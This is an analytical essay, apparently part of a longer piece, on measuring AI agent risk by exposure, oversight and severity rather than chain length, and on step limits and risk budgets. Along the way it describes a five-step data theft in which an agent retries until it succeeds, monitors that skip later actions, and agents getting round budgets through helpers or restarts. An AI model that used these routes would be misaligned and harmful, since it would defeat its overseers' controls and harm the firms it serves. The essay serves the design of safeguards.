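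Ranking risk by exposure can be misleading, as tests of self-driving cars show. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, compared four companies that tested cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They counted disengagements, which are not crashes but occasions when a car left self-driving mode. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles, over roughly 2.7 million miles. Zoox had only 58 but the highest rate, 0.593 per 1,000 miles, over about 98,000 miles. Ranking the companies by distance driven would have made Waymo look the most dangerous, and ranking agents by chain length risks the same mistake.

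Pan and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's exposure in tool calls or hours of work. The statistical methods already exist, but Pan and colleagues know of no collection of field records that links agents' failures to how much the agents had done.

A kilometre past a school also differs in risk from one on an empty motorway. Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, proposes counting events that could become accidents and that demand a road user's attention. For an agent, that would mean counting only consequential actions such as payments, as in the second version of Osogami's proposal. Elvik also expects a smaller share of events to end in accidents as the number of events grows, though he does not consider the studies he presents a stringent test of this. Harm from agents could likewise grow more slowly than the number of actions if their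 owners fix the faults that heavy use reveals.

### When length ranks agents correctly

Let n be the number of actions in a run and h the average expected harm per action, so that H = n × h. A longer run A is riskier than a shorter run B exactly when

n_A / n_B > h_B / h_A

If run A is longer but run B does more harm per action, A is riskier only if the ratio of their lengths is larger than the ratio of their harm per action. The sandbox run was 133 times as long as the live one, but each live action was 500,000 times as harmful, so the live run was riskier despite being shorter. Runs can differ in length by a factor of several thousand, while the expected harm of an action can range from a fraction of a cent to the loss of a company. Length is therefore most useful for comparing agents that do similar work with the same access.

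If every action has the same h, length always ranks runs correctly by risk. For that to be roughly true, the agents must take similar actions, have similar access, seldom recover from their errors and work under constant oversight. For each condition, the table gives an example in which it fails and the longer run is safer. The access row repeats the earlier example. In the other rows, a risky action has a 1% chance of an error, and an uncaught error costs $1,000.

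| Condition that fails | Longer run | Shorter run |
|---|---|---|
| Similar actions | 300 harmless reads and one payment: $10 | 20 payments: $200 |
| Similar access | 400 actions in a sandbox: $4 | 3 actions on a live system: $15,000 |
| Little recovery | 10 changes, each followed by a check that catches and repairs 90% of errors: $10 | 10 changes without checks: $100 |
| Constant oversight | 100 payments under a monitor that stops 90% of errors: $100 | 40 payments without a monitor: $400 |

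Counting only payments would correct the first row, but payments also vary in size. *AURA-Eval* contrasts transfers of $500 and $500,000, which an agent can make with the same tool. It also distinguishes the number of people or files an action touches directly from how much else depends on them. An agent that changes one shared settings file may stop every program that reads it.

Two agents can also appear to have similar access when they don't. A borrower in trouble often draws the rest of a credit line before defaulting, so banks count part of the unused credit as money at risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* would treat an agent's dormant permissions and routes to higher privileges the same way. Suppose an agent's job puts $10,000 at risk, but a stored password would let it reach another $490,000. If the firm counts 20% of that $490,000, the amount at risk is $108,000. Nobody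 has good data for choosing the percentage, but leaving the password out is the same as choosing zero.

In the recovery row, the checks double the length of the run but remove nine tenths of the harm. An agent that skipped them to stay within a length limit could therefore cause ten times as much harm.

When longer runs get proportionally less oversight, length can still rank agents correctly, but it understates the difference between them. Suppose a supervisor reviews only the first 50 payments of any run and stops 90% of the errors in them. A run of 50 payments has an expected harm of $50. In a run of 100, the second 50 go unreviewed and add $500, so doubling the length multiplies the expected harm by 11. Firms that monitor only their longest runs create the opposite problem, as the last row of the table shows.

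### Harms that need a whole sequence

The sum works for mistakes, where one action can do damage by itself, but not for a theft in which an agent has to find a password, log in, locate the files, pack them and send them out. Each of those steps may look harmless by itself. One could assign all the harm to the last step, but then the chance that sending a file does harm would depend on everything the agent had done before.

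Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, and the agent can retry a failed step, with each retry using one more action. With a limit of four actions, the theft is impossible. With five it succeeds 33% of the time, with seven 85%, and with ten 99%. Further actions make almost no difference, so a limit of 100 would offer no real protection against this theft.

Risk rises with the number of steps an agent is allowed, but falls with the number a harm requires. If the agent can't retry, a theft that takes 20 steps succeeds about 1% of the time. So a long plan may be less dangerous than a short one with the same goal, because it has more steps that can fail.

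Deliberate harm also changes what p means. For mistakes, p is something like an accident rate. But an attacker, or an agent with aims of its own, chooses the actions that serve its purpose, so the worst outcome within the agent's reach matters more than the average one. The agent's access is then a better guide to risk than a long record of harmless actions.

### Frameworks with several dimensions

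Several frameworks rate agents on more than one scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses four: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It connects the level of risk most directly with efficacy, which combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Length appears only in one suggested measure of goal complexity, the length of the plan a task requires.

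The examples show why autonomy and efficacy have separate scales. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get level 3 out of 5 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets level 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a simulated board, while Claude gets level 3. A Waymo car gets level 4 for both.

The efficacy scale has three kinds of environment: simulated, mediated (where the agent acts through people) and physical. A company's live database fits none of them well, since an agent can delete it without a person's help and without touching a physical object. The scale in effect adds points for control to points for the environment, except that an agent that can only observe always scores zero. An agent with complete control of a simulation therefore reaches level 3, the same as an agent with slight control over physical objects. The expected-harm model multiplies its factors, so control over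 something worthless does no harm. Adding levels would amount to multiplying if each level stood for, say, ten times as much harm as the one below it, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not define them that way. They present the scale as a rough guide and suggest that including speed, scale and reversibility could improve it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines levels of autonomy by the user's role in oversight. The user is an operator who directs the work at the lowest level, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and, at the highest level, an observer whose only control is an emergency off switch. The framework separates autonomy from what the agent can do. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and little power to act. Even the highest level of autonomy may be justified in a sandbox.

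However, the user's role does not determine the chance of catching an error. The same essay compares an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a user to click "approve", and concludes that their risks are similar. It proposes certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. A developer who gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate. Such a certificate is more useful than a level alone because it ties the permitted autonomy to access. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

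Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, that risks to people grow with the control people cede. Their scale runs from a model that has no influence on what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code. On that scale, an agent that writes and tests programs in a sandbox all night ranks above a system that chooses one tool call, even if the call deletes a customer database. The claim is more plausible when it compares two versions of the same system. For example, if a firm stops reviewing an agent's payments and changes nothing else, c falls and expected harm rises.

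Mitchell and colleagues rely on a review of research, product descriptions and surveys, not a measurement of how often harm occurs. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. This illustrates why c matters when s is enormous, but it does not show that every increase in autonomy makes a system more dangerous, and Mitchell and colleagues list benefits that grow with autonomy. They recommend against full autonomy, which they define as writing and running code beyond preset constraints, and prefer systems over which people keep some control.

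### Measuring severity separately from success

All these frameworks need estimates of how bad an agent's failures are, which a success rate does not provide. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, measured the two separately for 15 models. On simulated customer-service tasks, an AI judge looked for broken rules, such as changing a booking without authority or refunding the wrong amount. It rated each violation as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is

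1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

The most recent leading models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or medium severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

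But their safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, the same as one that commits a serious violation in 2.5% of tasks. The weights also make the worst violation only four times as bad as the mildest, while the errors in the two invented runs differed in cost by a factor of 50,000. Only the worst violation in each task counts, so ten wrong refunds in one long run lower the score no more than one does. The score can show whether a model breaks rules less often than its predecessor, but to estimate harm, a firm would have to replace the weights with its own costs.

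Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful if somebody reviews its work but unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately.

### What a step limit does well

A limit on steps is a good way to stop an agent that is getting nowhere. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents caught in endless loops, lists such limits in several common toolkits. One of them, LangChain, warns developers that removing its limit may cause an infinite loop. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, and Claude attributed 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. An automatic limit can stop such an agent when no user is watching.

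*Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) measured how a step limit affects the performance of an agent that answers questions about long videos. On 217 questions chosen to strain the limit, accuracy peaked at 43.8% with a limit of 125 steps and was 42.9% with 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Average token use rose by 19% from the lowest limit tested to the highest. In a separate comparison with the limit fixed at 125, warning the agent once it had used 65% of its steps cut token use by about 12%, because fewer runs kept looping until they reached the limit. The agent only answered questions, so the experiment concerns wasted work rather than harm.

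A limit on chain length also caps how much a person has to review. If checking an action takes ten seconds, a run limited to 360 actions takes at most an hour to check, so a reviewer with six runs to check in a day can plan for up to six hours of work.

But developers need to know what their limit counts. In Anthropic's guide to its agent loop, an agent fixes a bug in four turns, and the third turn contains both an edit and a test, so limiting turns is not the same as limiting actions. The guide also offers a spending limit, which controls the bill more directly. A limit of two turns would have stopped the agent harmlessly, before it made the edit. But stopping an agent after it has taken money from one account and before it has paid it into another does harm. An early warning like the one in the video experiment could give an agent time to finish such a transfer or reverse it.

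### Limits that vary with access

The expected-harm model suggests a way to set different limits for different kinds of access. If a firm accepts an expected harm of B dollars per run, the number of actions it can allow is

n = B / (p(1 − c)s)

With a budget of $50 in expected harm, the sandbox agent could take 5,000 actions, at one cent of expected harm each. An agent that makes $1,000 payments, with a 1% error rate and a check that catches 90% of errors, could make 50 payments. The agent on the live system could take no actions without approval, because a single action has an expected harm of $5,000.

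*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a more detailed version that borrows from insurance. Before an agent takes any action with an outside effect, the system prices the action and compares that price with what remains of a fixed reserve. If the price is too high, the system switches to a safer action, escalates the decision or records that it could not proceed. An agent could then run thousands of harmless tests and still have to stop before its first large payment. *CENTRY* (2026) similarly defines risk as expected harm and divides a risk budget among the parts of an AI system.

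Such a budget is only as good as the estimates behind it. If the true error rate for payments were 10%, the firm should have allowed five payments, not 50. Severity is even harder to estimate because, as Pan and colleagues point out, most of an agent's failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A firm could watch thousands of payments without seeing the kind of failure that accounts for most of the expected harm. Requiring approval for irreversible actions with severe consequences would be safer than relying on a low estimate of their expected harm.

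A budget that scores each action separately also misses the five-step theft, unless sending a file counts for more once the agent has read private data. The budget should apply to the account or database at risk rather than to each run. Otherwise, an agent could get around it by using helpers or restarting, as it could with a limit on actions.
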